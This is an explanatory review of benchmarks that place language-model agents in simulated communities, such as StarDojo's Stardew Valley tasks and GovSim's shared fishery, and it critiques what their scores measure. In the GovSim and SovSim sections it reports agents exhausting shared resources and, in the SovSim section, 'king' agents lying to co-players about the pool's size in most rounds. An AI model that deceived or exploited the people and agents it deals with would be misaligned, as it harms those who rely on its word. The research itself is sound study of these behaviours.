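# Testing AI agents on work, trade and social life in simulated communities

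## What these tests are and how they are built

A simulated community is a computer program whose inhabitants act in a small shared world of places, goods and rules for simulated days, months or years. Social scientists have long used such programs to study how markets, migration and inequality arise from individual behaviour. Since 2023 researchers have also used language models as the inhabitants. Some want to know how closely the models imitate people. Others use the community as a test, in which a model has to earn a living and deal with others by trading, making friends, sharing a resource or keeping an agreement.

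An *agent* in this literature is an AI system that observes a situation, chooses actions and sees their results. A model that plants a field, finds it dry the next morning and waters it is an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question about irrigation. The *environment* is the simulated world and its rules, which determine what actions an agent can take, what resources those actions use and what results they have. A typical rule is that an hour of digging uses up energy and clears one patch of ground.

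*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent of this kind as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of what has happened. This code, also called a *scaffold*, might store the note "the neighbour lent me a plough on Monday" and put it back into the prompt on Friday, which gives the agent a memory that the model alone lacks. Any score in these tests therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold.

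### Why work and social life go into one test

The argument for testing work and social life together starts from their dependence on each other in ordinary life. *StarDojo* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks in the farming video game Stardew Valley, describes this dependence as a loop. Players can give away their harvest as gifts or use it to take part in festivals, and villagers who like them share recipes, send useful items and offer help. Work and social life also draw on the same hours and energy, so doing more of one leaves less for the other.

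Earlier tests mostly covered either work and trade or social life. Tan and colleagues point to game environments that have plenty to produce but hardly any society, and to games of bluff and deduction in which agents talk a lot but produce nothing. *MiniCorp* (2026), a study of agents running a company, makes a similar distinction between social simulations, where success means resembling humans, and business simulations, where a single operator tries to make money.

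An invented example shows what two separate tests would miss. An agent has ten working hours a day over a twenty-day season and must eat six baskets of food every evening. An hour of field work by hand yields one basket. A neighbour has a spare plough that doubles the yield and will lend it for the rest of the season to anyone who has given twelve hours of help.

An agent that only farms harvests 200 baskets, eats 120 and finishes with 80. An agent that only helps the neighbour has nothing to eat on the first evening and is eliminated, even if the neighbour likes it. A third agent farms for six hours a day, which is just enough to eat, and helps for the other four. After three days it has the plough, so it farms all ten hours at two baskets an hour for the remaining seventeen days and finishes with 238 baskets. Its advantage comes entirely from how it divided the day, not from greater skill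 at farming or conversation, so a separate test of either skill would not have detected it.

When an agent does badly in a combined test, it is harder to tell which ability failed than it is with separate tests. Tan and colleagues found that their agents did poorly on social tasks partly because they could not find their way across the map to the right villager, so those results are weak evidence about social skill. Combined tests are still better at showing whether an agent can manage the trade-off.

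### Four design choices

These tests differ mainly in who the other inhabitants are, how closely work and social life depend on each other, how long the simulation lasts, and what the researchers score.

A **co-player** is another decision-maker in the same environment, such as the neighbour with the plough. It can be a model, a program or a person. The simplest kind is a *scripted character*, whose behaviour the program fixes in advance. For example, a scripted neighbour might always lend the plough after exactly twelve hours, no matter who asks. StarDojo's villagers are scripted characters. They make results easy to repeat, but an agent cannot negotiate new agreements with them, and they never break an agreement.

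Many researchers use copies of the model under test instead. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, in which five agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish. All five run on the same model, as the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes. Copies can respond to an offer or a threat, but they may also cooperate well simply because they reason alike. Mixing models removes that advantage, but part of what looks like an agent's character then comes from the agents around it. In *Emergence World*, a simulated town, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on the same model behaved differently in a mixed population than when all the agents shared that model.

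*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) separates the rules of a situation from the population that plays it. It places the same agent in the majority in some trials, where the agent sets the local custom, and in the minority in others, where the agent has to work out what the custom is. People are the most realistic co-players but the hardest to control, because a customer or trading partner never behaves exactly the same way twice.

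Whoever the co-players are, most of the interesting cases are *mixed-motive situations*, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The agent and its neighbour both gain from a deal over the plough, but each would like the other to do more of the work. Smith and colleagues argue that most earlier benchmarks left out mixed-motive situations because they used either fixed partners or outright competition.

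**Coupling.** Work and social life can share a world without affecting each other much. In the example, the pure helper would do fine if it did not need to eat, and helping would be a waste of time if the plough added nothing to the harvest. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AIvilization v0* that many simulated societies contain only one subsystem, or several that are loosely linked, so agents rarely have to give up one goal for another. In their world, an agent needs food and energy to work, specific materials for each product, and enough education for the better jobs, and every trade moves the market price for everyone else. Tight coupling forces agents to make trade-offs, but it also makes their results harder to explain, since a poor agent may have traded badly, studied too little or arrived after prices rose.

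**Length.** A *run* is one complete play-through from a given starting state, such as one twenty-day season. Researchers usually repeat runs because chance can decide the outcome of a single one. Piatti and colleagues ran each simulation five times. The *horizon* is how long a run lasts, in simulated or real time, and it can change the result. In the plough example, the pure farmer still leads by 16 spare baskets to 14 on the fourth evening but falls behind on the fifth, so a researcher who stopped after four days would pick the wrong winner.

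Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, found something similar in a simulated Nepalese town of 100 agents. They compared the agents' wealth rankings at the start and end of a run, using a score where 1 means that nobody changed places. The score was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, 0.832 after twelve and 0.752 after twenty-six, although the last figure comes from a single run. A two-week run, which is a common length in this field, would have suggested that the rankings hardly change.

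Long runs also expose declines in agents' performance. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), where one agent operates a simulated vending machine, the models of that time often got worse as the run went on, even though each step is simple. However, the amount of simulated time is a poor guide to how demanding a run is. A GovSim run covers up to twelve months, but each agent makes only one harvest decision a month. In the Nepalese town, two weeks contain about 28,000 tool calls, or roughly 280 per agent.

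**Scoring.** The simplest method is to count completed tasks, which a program can do by checking, for example, whether an agent has delivered a parsnip. A related method is to compare earnings. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) has six agents run the farms, roasters and retailers of a coffee trade for 90 simulated days, and scores each on its net income. Neither method measures whether an agent prospered at its neighbours' expense.

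Measures of group outcomes come closer to answering that question. Piatti and colleagues record, among other things, the share of runs in which the fish last the full twelve months, while Smith and colleagues use the share of players who end up cooperating. Inequality is usually measured with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group holds everything. It is the sum of the absolute differences between each member's holdings and every other member's, counting each pair twice, divided by twice the number of members times the group's total. Five fishers with ten tons each score 0. If one of them has all fifty tons, the differences add up to 400 and the divisor is 500, which gives 0.8, the highest value possible in a group of five.

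The remaining option is a rating, from people or from a *model judge*, a language model that rates the behaviour of other agents. The judge might read the agent's conversation with its neighbour and give the agent seven out of ten for courtesy. Ratings can cover things that the program does not count, but they depend on the rater's taste.

*Construct validity* is whether a score measures the ability it is named after. If a simulated neighbour lends his plough to any agent that stands in the field for twelve hours, a "friendship score" based on loans measures how long the agent stood there. *Predictive validity* is whether a score predicts behaviour in another setting, here among real people. An agent that wins over a simulated neighbour may not win over a human farmer, and only a comparison with human farmers can show whether it does.

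### Sugarscape, Smallville and Project Sid

The oldest direct ancestor of these tests is Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell (1996) presented in *Growing Artificial Societies*. It contained no language models. Its inhabitants follow simple programmed rules on a grid where sugar grows. According to *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025), a review of the field, each inhabitant looks at every cell within its range of vision, moves to the one with the most sugar, or the nearest of these if several tie, and collects the sugar. Moving burns sugar at a rate that differs between individuals, and an inhabitant with none left dies. These rules were enough to produce a distribution of wealth. When Epstein and Axtell added seasons, the population migrated and hibernated. A market formed when they added a second good, spice, and allowed trade.

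Sugarscape combined survival with trade, which many later simulations did not. But it could not test competence, because its inhabitants follow a fixed rule and make no choices that could be better or worse. The review classifies it as a thought experiment about societies in general.

Researchers have recently turned Sugarscape into a test by keeping the grid, replacing the agents' rule with a language model and scoring the results. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents use one unit of energy to stand still, two to move and 150 to reproduce. They can send each other messages, and nobody tells them to stay alive. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a version in which half of the agents burn sugar quickly and the other half burn spice quickly, so survival depends on trade with neighbours who have the opposite need. It calculates the survival rate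 as deaths from old age divided by all deaths from old age or starvation.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced Smallville, the best-known simulated town, with 25 agents built on GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. Much of the work went into the scaffold. It stored each agent's experiences as sentences, retrieved those that were recent, important or relevant to the moment, condensed them now and then into broader conclusions, and used the result to plan the agent's day.

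The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party and ran the simulated town for two game days. By the end, thirteen agents knew about the party, including the host. Twelve had an invitation, and five of them came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Over the two days, the share of the 300 possible pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 16.7% to 74%.

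For the main evaluation, 100 people ranked interview answers by how believable they were. The full scaffold ranked above versions with parts of the memory removed, and above answers that crowdworkers had written in character. But an agent can be believable without being competent, and one that forgets an appointment may be very believable. Smallville had a pharmacist and a café host, but Tan and colleagues' table comparing environments lists it as having neither production nor an economic system. Agents therefore gave up almost nothing by being generous, which matters all the more because Park and colleagues found them too cooperative. The party's host rarely refused a suggestion, even one that did not fit her interests. Park and colleagues called for longer runs and more rigorous benchmarks.

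In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera placed agents in a world with real production, the video game Minecraft, where players dig up materials and make the tools they need to reach rarer materials. In one experiment, 25 agents working alone collected an average of 17 different items each in half an hour. In others, groups of 30 settled into roles such as farmer, guard and blacksmith, but only when the scaffold included a module for tracking what others intended. Another group paid about 20 per cent of their goods in tax, as the law required. In one run, agents campaigning against the tax swayed a vote, the rate fell, and payments dropped to 9 per cent. The largest simulation that Altera analysed had 500 agents, including 20 "priests" who spread a joke religion.

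Altera's Project Sid measured work and social life in separate experiments, and no score measured whether an agent that spent time on others could still provide for itself. In the item-collecting experiment, the agents started too far apart to meet. The social measures were also loose. An agent counted as a convert once it had used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", but a sceptic might use those words too. To check whether agents could tell who was likeable, Altera had a language model rate each agent's personality description and then, with the same prompt, the opinions other agents had formed of it. Some of the agreement between the two sets of ratings may come from how the model tends to rate. Altera named further limits, including that the agents could not see and lacked robust drives such as survival and curiosity.

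## StarDojo: farming and friendship in Stardew Valley

Stardew Valley is a commercial video game in which the player inherits a run-down farm and restores it. A game day runs from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. and takes about 14 minutes of real time. The player begins each day with 270 points of energy. Digging, chopping and watering use up energy, while food and sleep restore it. The year has four seasons of 28 days, and some crops grow only in certain seasons. The valley has 45 villagers, each with a daily routine and personal tastes. They run shops and hold festivals, and the player can befriend them or, in some cases, marry them.

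In July 2025 Tan and colleagues turned Stardew Valley into StarDojo, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in farming, crafting, exploration, combat and social life. An agent has 30 steps for an easy task, 50 for a medium one and 150 for a hard one, where a step is one round of observing and acting. An easy farming task might be to till five tiles of soil. In a medium one, the agent may have to find or buy its own seeds. A hard one, such as growing garlic from seed and watering it daily until the harvest, can last several in-game days. To make testing cheaper, Tan and colleagues selected 100 tasks from the early part of the game and called this set StarDojo-Lite. It has 21 tasks in farming, 14 in crafting, 28 in exploration, 12 in combat and 25 in social life.

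StarDojo also has an open task, in which the agent starts a new game and tries to earn one million coins. This usually takes a player hundreds of game days. The agent would have to plan for the seasons, open up new areas, improve its skills and make friends with villagers who can help. This task therefore comes closest to the combined test of work and social life that Tan and colleagues intended.

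StarDojo reports model scores from the Lite set. Each Lite task starts from a saved game, and a program often adds the items the agent needs. An agent asked to bring a villager a present does not also have to keep a farm going that week. Agents therefore rarely have to trade off work against social life, as players of the full game often do.

### One step of play

The program pauses the game before each step, so the agent can take as long as it needs to choose an action. The agent receives a screenshot and a text description of the character's health, energy and money, the time, day and season, the items the character carries, any open menu, and the contents of a seven-by-seven square of tiles centered on the character. The agent has to rely on the screenshot for anything outside that square.

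The scaffold gives the agent a fixed prompt that explains the basic tools and states that the agent always stands at position (0, 0) and can affect only the four tiles next to it. The prompt also contains eight questions, such as whether a menu is open and whether the target is within reach, which the agent answers in writing before choosing at most two actions. The agent also receives the picture and the action from the previous step, but nothing older.

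Suppose the task is to till five tiles. The agent might select the hoe and use it on the tile below. The game resumes, the character digs, and the game pauses again. A program then compares the game's state with its state one step earlier, finds one more tilled tile and raises the agent's progress from zero to one. The task ends when progress reaches five or when the agent has used its 30 steps. Because the program counts changes, tiles already tilled at the start do not add to its progress.

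Tan and colleagues withheld two aids that StarDojo can provide: an action that takes the character straight to a named place, and a list of the people, buildings and exits on the current map. They write that the list can improve performance a good deal in some tasks, but they wanted to see whether agents could explore by sight.

### The friendship counter

The game keeps a friendship score for each villager. The Stardew Valley Wiki, a public reference site for players, lists the rules on its *Friendship* page. Each heart represents 250 points, and most villagers have a ten-heart meter. Talking to a villager normally adds 20 points, once a day, and a day without a conversation usually subtracts two. Delivering an item a villager has requested adds 150. Searching a rubbish bin within seven tiles of a villager subtracts 25, except with Linus, where it adds five.

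The player can give each villager one gift a day and two a week, plus one on the villager's birthday. A gift that the villager loves adds 80 points, a liked one 45 and a neutral one 20. A disliked gift costs 20 points and a hated one 40. For loved and liked gifts, the full calculation is:

points = occasion × taste × quality

The occasion multiplier is 1 on an ordinary day, 5 for the player's assigned recipient at the winter festival and 8 on the recipient's birthday. The quality multiplier ranges from 1 for a normal item to 1.5 for iridium, the best grade. A loved gift of iridium quality is therefore worth 80 × 1.5 = 120 points on an ordinary day and 960 points, or almost four hearts, on a birthday.

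These rules reward regular visits and attention to individual tastes, which also matter in real friendships, but the counter is otherwise crude. A greeting earns 20 points whatever the player's motives, and StarDojo's agents cannot phrase one themselves because they can only interact with a villager and choose from menus. A marriage candidate with ten hearts always accepts a proposal. Until the player proposes to someone, courting every candidate in town at once harms none of the relationships. An agent could master these rules without understanding how people react to flattery, excuses or a broken promise.

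### Bringing Elliott a pomegranate

One of the medium-difficulty social tasks in the Lite set is to earn 100 friendship points with a villager named Elliott. The program loads a new game, sets the clock to 11 a.m. and puts one pomegranate of iridium quality (level 4 in the game's code) in the agent's bag.

Elliott is a writer who lives alone in a cabin on the beach, and pomegranates are among his favourite gifts, according to the Stardew Valley Wiki's *Elliott* page. On a regular day, he leaves the cabin for the general store at 11:30 a.m. and starts home at 5:30 p.m., according to a guide by the games site Game Rant. The agent starts half an hour of game time before he leaves. It has 50 steps to leave the farm, reach the beach or the shop, find Elliott, stand next to him, select the pomegranate and hand it over.

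The gift adds 120 points, more than the 100 the task requires. A pomegranate of normal quality would also be enough, since it adds 80 points and a conversation adds 20. After the gift, the program adds the change in Elliott's counter since the previous step to the agent's progress and marks the task as complete. One meeting is enough, and the agent needs no information about Elliott's tastes because the program has already chosen the gift.

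In the ordinary game, the player would first have to obtain a pomegranate, which grows on a fruit tree, so the friendship would depend on earlier work on the farm. The setup removes that requirement, and the agent mainly has to walk. All seven models that Tan and colleagues tested failed the task in all three runs.

A hard task in the same set requires 200 friendship points with another villager, Harvey, within 150 steps. Here the program supplies no gift. Harvey loves coffee, pickles and wine, so an agent could bring him one of these on two consecutive days and talk to him both times, which would earn 2 × (80 + 20) = 200 points. This does take some planning across days. StarDojo's online documentation, *Tasks*, describes the hard social tasks as building high levels of friendship and testing "adaptive social intelligence". But 200 points, the highest friendship target with a villager in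 the Lite set, is less than one heart out of ten.

### Results for models of early 2025

Tan and colleagues ran every Lite task three times with each of seven models, all from early 2025. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Farming | Crafting | Exploration | Combat | Social | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.6 | 26.2 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.7 |
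| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5 | 23.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.6 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.1 | 14.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.5 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 72B | 11.1 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

GPT-4.1 came first with 38 successes in 300 attempts, and 36 of those were on easy tasks. No model completed a hard task. The few successes on medium tasks were all in exploration, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 4 out of 24. Farming went comparatively well because the weeds, stones and soil lie close to where the agent starts, often within the square that the text describes.

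These scores are a poor guide to how later models would perform, since those models are far more capable in general. The test is inexpensive to repeat. One round of the Lite set cost $20.60 with GPT-4.1 and $38.70 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most expensive model for which Tan and colleagues give a price.

They also sorted the agents' errors into four groups. Errors of visual understanding made up 42%. For example, one agent kept digging at the tile in front of it because it did not see that the tile was already tilled. Another 21% were errors of multimodal reasoning, in which the agent failed to reconcile the picture with the text. An agent might keep swinging its axe at a tree it thought was within reach, although the text described the neighbouring tile as empty. Errors of long-term planning, such as failing to get home and sleep on time, made up a further 21%. The remaining 16% were errors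 of low-level control, such as moving so cautiously that the agent ran out of steps.

None of the four groups is for social mistakes, such as giving a villager something he hates or neglecting him for a week, so the classification could not have shown them as a separate problem. Such mistakes may have been rare, since most agents never got far enough to make them.

Further experiments tested GPT-4.1 on five basic tasks with either the text or the picture removed. The agent did worse on all five without the text because it could not steer well by the picture alone. Removing the picture made it much worse at navigation tasks, such as walking to the bus stop, because it could no longer see beyond three tiles. The agents mostly used the picture to set a rough direction and the text for the last few tiles.

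In another version, the game kept running while the model was thinking. GPT-4.1 could take more than ten seconds to answer, and by then the bug it was trying to hit had often moved away. The delays also hurt slower tasks. Twenty game hours pass in about 14 real minutes, so a ten-second delay uses up about 14 minutes of game time, and 50 such delays add up to about twelve hours. This is consistent with what Tan and colleagues observed when the agent had to chop 20 pieces of wood. With pauses, it could finish in two game hours, but without them the job could take more than twelve and often ran into the night. The main scores come from the version that pauses while the agent thinks, whereas real customers and neighbours do not always wait.

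### What the social score measures

The social scores range from 5.3% to 8.0%, or four to six successes in 75 attempts (25 tasks, three runs each). Gemma 3 27B, the weakest model overall, ties with Gemini 2.5 Pro for the best social score and beats GPT-4.1. Half of Gemma's twelve successes in the whole benchmark were on social tasks.

These results do not show that Gemma is better than the other models at social tasks. Even if the 75 attempts were independent, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%, and six with a rate of about 4% to 16%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each model tried the same 25 tasks three times, so the attempts are not independent. Results also varied between runs. The average and standard deviation that Tan and colleagues report imply that GPT-4.1 completed two social tasks in two of its runs and none in the other.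 The test was so hard for these models that nearly all of them scored close to zero, and one or two lucky attempts decided their order.

Another problem is that the label "social" would probably lead a reader to expect a different division of tasks. Only nine of the 25 social tasks concern a relationship: in three the agent must talk to someone, in four it must give a present, and in two it must earn friendship points. The other 16 are mostly errands, such as buying five beers, selling parsnips, paying for a larger backpack or moving a chicken coop. One task is to drop a parsnip into a shipping bin, and another is to have such a bin demolished. The documentation defines social tasks as including transactions with shopkeepers and craftsmen. Befriending a cat counts as farming, and a story quest named "Introductions", which brings 100 friendship points with each of 28 townspeople, counts as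 exploration.

Tan and colleagues blame the low scores mainly on navigation, and the task setups give this explanation considerable support. In tasks that involve talking or giving presents, the agent has to find the villager on its own. Agents often moved only one tile per action. At that rate, with two actions a step, an agent can cover at most 60 tiles in an easy task and 100 in a medium one, including detours. Agents also regularly failed to recognise the exits between parts of the map. Even an agent with good social skills would fail these tasks if it couldn't reach the villager.

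Walking distance cannot be the whole explanation, however. In eight of the 17 easy social tasks, the agent starts inside the right shop, so each model had 24 attempts that required no journey across the map. No model succeeded more than six times across all the social tasks, so none can have exceeded 25% on these eight.

In a successful run of the beer task, GPT-4.1 recognised that it could deal with the shopkeeper across the counter. In a failed run, it tried to walk right up to him and did not realise that it should interact at the counter. The agent misjudged which tile responds to which action, and it is hard to see this as a misreading of the shopkeeper, although a person might call staying on the customers' side of the counter a social convention. Trouble crossing the map therefore accounts for only part of the failures, and a broader weakness in judging space probably explains more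 of them.

Researchers could restore the two aids that Tan and colleagues withheld, the travel action and the list of people, to measure their effect. If an agent still failed to make friends, its low score would be better evidence of a social weakness. If it succeeded, the original score mostly measured wayfinding. The villagers would still be scripted characters in either case. In the current version of their paper, Tan and colleagues state that StarDojo does not measure social intelligence in general, a more modest position than in the documentation, which refers to adaptive social intelligence.

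### Game guides in the training data

The Stardew Valley Wiki lists what each villager loves and hates, including Jodi's fondness for pancakes, and sites such as Game Rant publish the villagers' hourly schedules. Language models learn from large amounts of web text, so the models in the test had probably seen such material in training. An agent could then know Elliott's tastes without having met him, and a good score would partly reflect recall from training.

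Knowing the villagers' tastes and timetables is unlikely to have made much difference to the 2025 results. The gift tasks specify both the villager and the present, so the agent gains nothing from knowing tastes. Timetables could help more, because the agent is not told where villagers are, but knowing that someone is at the beach until 11:30 is of little use to an agent that cannot find its way there.

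The problem would grow as models get better at moving around. Harvey's task leaves the choice of gift to the agent, and a model that remembers the wiki can choose coffee straight away. The million-coin task gives a model even more chance to use remembered advice, since players have written at length about which crops and investments earn the most. Two models with equal social ability could get different scores because one has retained more of the guides. Old guides might also mislead an agent, because the game's designers have changed many villagers' tastes over the years. Harvey, for instance, came to dislike a range of cooked dishes that a model may remember as safe presents.

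Researchers could separate recall from learning by shuffling the villagers' tastes and routines and comparing agents' scores with those from the original game. StarDojo already has commands for moving villagers and setting friendship levels, but new tastes would require further changes to the game. An agent could still discover the shuffled tastes by playing, since villagers who have reached one heart of friendship sometimes mention what a relative or friend loves or hates, and the game keeps a log of past gifts. Asking around about what someone likes and remembering the answer is closer to ordinary social skill than anything in the current Lite set, but the agent would need a scaffold that remembers more than one step.

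## GovSim: sharing a fishery without destroying it

A common-pool resource is a stock that many people can draw on and that shrinks with each person's use, such as a fishery, a pasture or an aquifer. Whoever takes an extra ton of fish keeps all of it, while the whole group bears the loss to the stock. Users can therefore ruin a resource that they all want to keep. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described this outcome in a 1968 essay, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that avoided it by monitoring use and agreeing on their own rules.

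GovSim puts five language-model agents in this situation. Unlike StarDojo's scripted villagers, they can make promises, break them and destroy one another's income.

### Rules and measures

Each month, the agents privately choose how much to harvest, all at the same time. The program then shows everyone what each agent took, and the agents talk freely. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to a cap of 100. The run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5, at which point it can no longer grow back. Piatti and colleagues wrote three versions with the same mathematics: fish in a lake, grass on a shared pasture, and clean water in a river that factories pollute. They worded the instructions to avoid nudging agents toward generosity or greed.

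Because the stock doubles every month, a group can take half of it each time without shrinking it. From a full lake of 100 tons, that is 50 tons, so five agents can take 10 each indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, they empty the lake in the third month. The first catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which double to 80. The second catch of 60 leaves 20, which double to 40, less than the 60 tons the agents want in the third month.

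The table applies GovSim's five main measures to these two groups.

| Measure | Definition | Ten tons each | Twelve tons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months that the stock stays above 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last 12 months | Success | Failure |
| Total gain | An agent's harvest over the whole run | 120 tons | 32 tons |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient of the agents' total gains | 0 | 0 |
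| Over-usage | Share of harvests above the sustainable limit | 0% | 0% or 100% |

Piatti and colleagues report inequality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a high score means an equal group. Their efficiency score compares the group's total catch with the 600 tons it could take in a year at 50 tons a month.

Over-usage in the example has two possible values, depending on which limit each agent's catch is compared with. The printed formula uses the limit for the whole group, which no single agent exceeds, so over-usage would be 0% even though the lake empties. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses an equal share of that limit instead, and by that standard all 15 harvests are excessive.

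### Results for the models of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of GovSim's three versions. Only five of the 13 models in their main results ever kept a resource going for 12 months. All 13 are now several generations old.

| Model | Survival rate | Months survived | Total gain per agent | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 10.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 21.0% |
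| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 | 15.7% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 | 27.1% |

The top three models succeeded in eight, seven and six runs out of 15, so chance could account for their order. The gap between them and the other eight models is much clearer, since most of those eight emptied the stock in the first month. Some still divided the fish quite evenly. Claude 3 Haiku scored 91 out of 100 for equality, although none of its runs got past the first month.

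GPT-4o's cooperation was also easy to disrupt. In another experiment, four agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average gain almost halved. In one run, however, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The Concordia Contest tests cooperation with unfamiliar co-players on a larger scale.

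### Talk among models and among people

To measure the value of conversation, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models with survival rates above 10%. Overuse of the resource then rose by about 22%. When the agents could talk, they usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. A model judge classified 54% of their remarks as negotiation, 45% as sharing information and 1% as excuses or rebukes.

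Laboratory experiments with people have had similar results. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, had groups of people decide repeatedly how much to invest in a shared resource that paid less when they overused it. Groups that could talk cooperated considerably more, even though nothing forced members to keep their word. Letting people fine one another without letting them talk helped much less, because the cost of the fines cancelled out the gain.

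Talking helps in both GovSim and the laboratory experiments, but it may help for different reasons. The laboratory resource was reset each round, so overuse in one round did not reduce what was available in the next. The people in the laboratory also had to trust strangers who thought independently, while GovSim's agents are copies of one model, which may make agreement easier.

### Could the agents do the arithmetic?

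Piatti and colleagues suspected that agents failed because they did not foresee the effects of their harvests. As a remedy, they tried a question from moral philosophy, "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and total gain rose by 29 units.

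However, the program had already calculated the sustainable amount and put it in the sentence. The agents received the moral reminder and the number together, so the experiment cannot show which helped. A version that asked the question without giving the number would test the reminder alone.

Piatti and colleagues also gave the models short problems about the game, 150 for each of four skills. Models that did better on the problems also survived longer. Skill at choosing a sustainable harvest when alone had the closest link to survival, accounting for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, though no model made that choice more than 30% of the time. These results fit the idea that poor reasoning caused the collapses, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because stronger models tend to be better at most things.

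Borah's experiments with newer models separate knowledge from behaviour more clearly. In his game, SovSim, four agents who cannot talk to each other draw on a pool of $120, which doubles each round but can never exceed $120. In the basic version they have equal rights, and each can take up to $30 a round. In the second, a "boss" with the same limit moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also moves last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

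Borah tested six of the models on the skills they needed, with 50 questions for each skill. All of them calculated the pool's regrowth almost perfectly. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable harvest every time in the test, yet its groups collapsed in the first or second round whenever there was a king. Another model, o4-mini, recognised every false announcement, but its groups collapsed just as fast.

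### Selfish or short-sighted?

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate was on average 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. Kings announced a false figure in 108 of the 115 rounds Borah examined. GPT-5 survived every run among equals or with a boss, but none with a king. GPT-4o survived all its runs with an honest king and 60% of those with a king who could lie.

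The greediest kings did badly even for themselves, although their behavior looks selfish. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the four members together earned an average of $42 before the pool collapsed, so the king cannot have made more than that. With GPT-4o, the group earned $953, shared almost equally, or about $238 each. A selfish king who looked more than one round ahead would have held back. The kings in GPT-4o's and o3's surviving runs did roughly this, taking little in the early rounds and a large share in the last.

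SovSim's agents also lose little by holding back. Taking $3 from the pool pays an agent $1, while leaving it there pays every member 75 cents, so an agent immediately gains only 25 cents more by taking it. This may help explain why five of the six models that Borah reports in most detail survived all their runs among equals without talking. The payoffs also make his efficiency score misleading, because the group earns most by taking nothing, while the score rewards harvesting half the pool.

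Borah based the game on an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) and compares the kings with the people in it. The 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round, GPT-4o took $17.40, GPT-5 $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini $72.60. But the people played only once and had no future income to protect, while the models had eleven rounds left. Borah also gives a figure for what the other players left, which cannot be right as he describes it because the average human king would have taken more than was there. In another version of the human experiment, the pool came from members' own contributions. Kings in that version took only 63 cents on average, although the payoffs were the same, so people too respond to how a situation is presented.

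A study of a shared energy reserve tests short-sightedness more directly. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) told four copies of a model to keep their own electricity supply going. The agents could store power, cut their demand or draw on the reserve, but they could not talk or see what the others had taken. The study used separate groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. All three models preserved the reserve when renewable supply could meet demand and overdrew it when demand was higher. In the harshest condition, early requests averaged 1.21 times the most that the reserve could replace.

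Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated that purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they valued service in each round at 95% of service in the round before. The agents behaved more like users who cared much less about the future. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the depletion, although the calculation cannot show whether the agents were impatient or failed to work out the consequences.

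Assigning relationships to the agents can also change the outcome, even when the rules and the model stay the same. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a paragraph to each agent's instructions that rated every pair's relationship from −1 to 1. The rating represented liking, trust or influence, depending on the experiment. They combined GovSim's five measures into a score out of 100, with extra weight on survival and over-usage. In groups of three, GPT-4.1 scored about 81 points higher with entirely friendly ties than with entirely hostile ones. Positive ties had a clear advantage in ten of the twelve combinations of model and kind of relationship.

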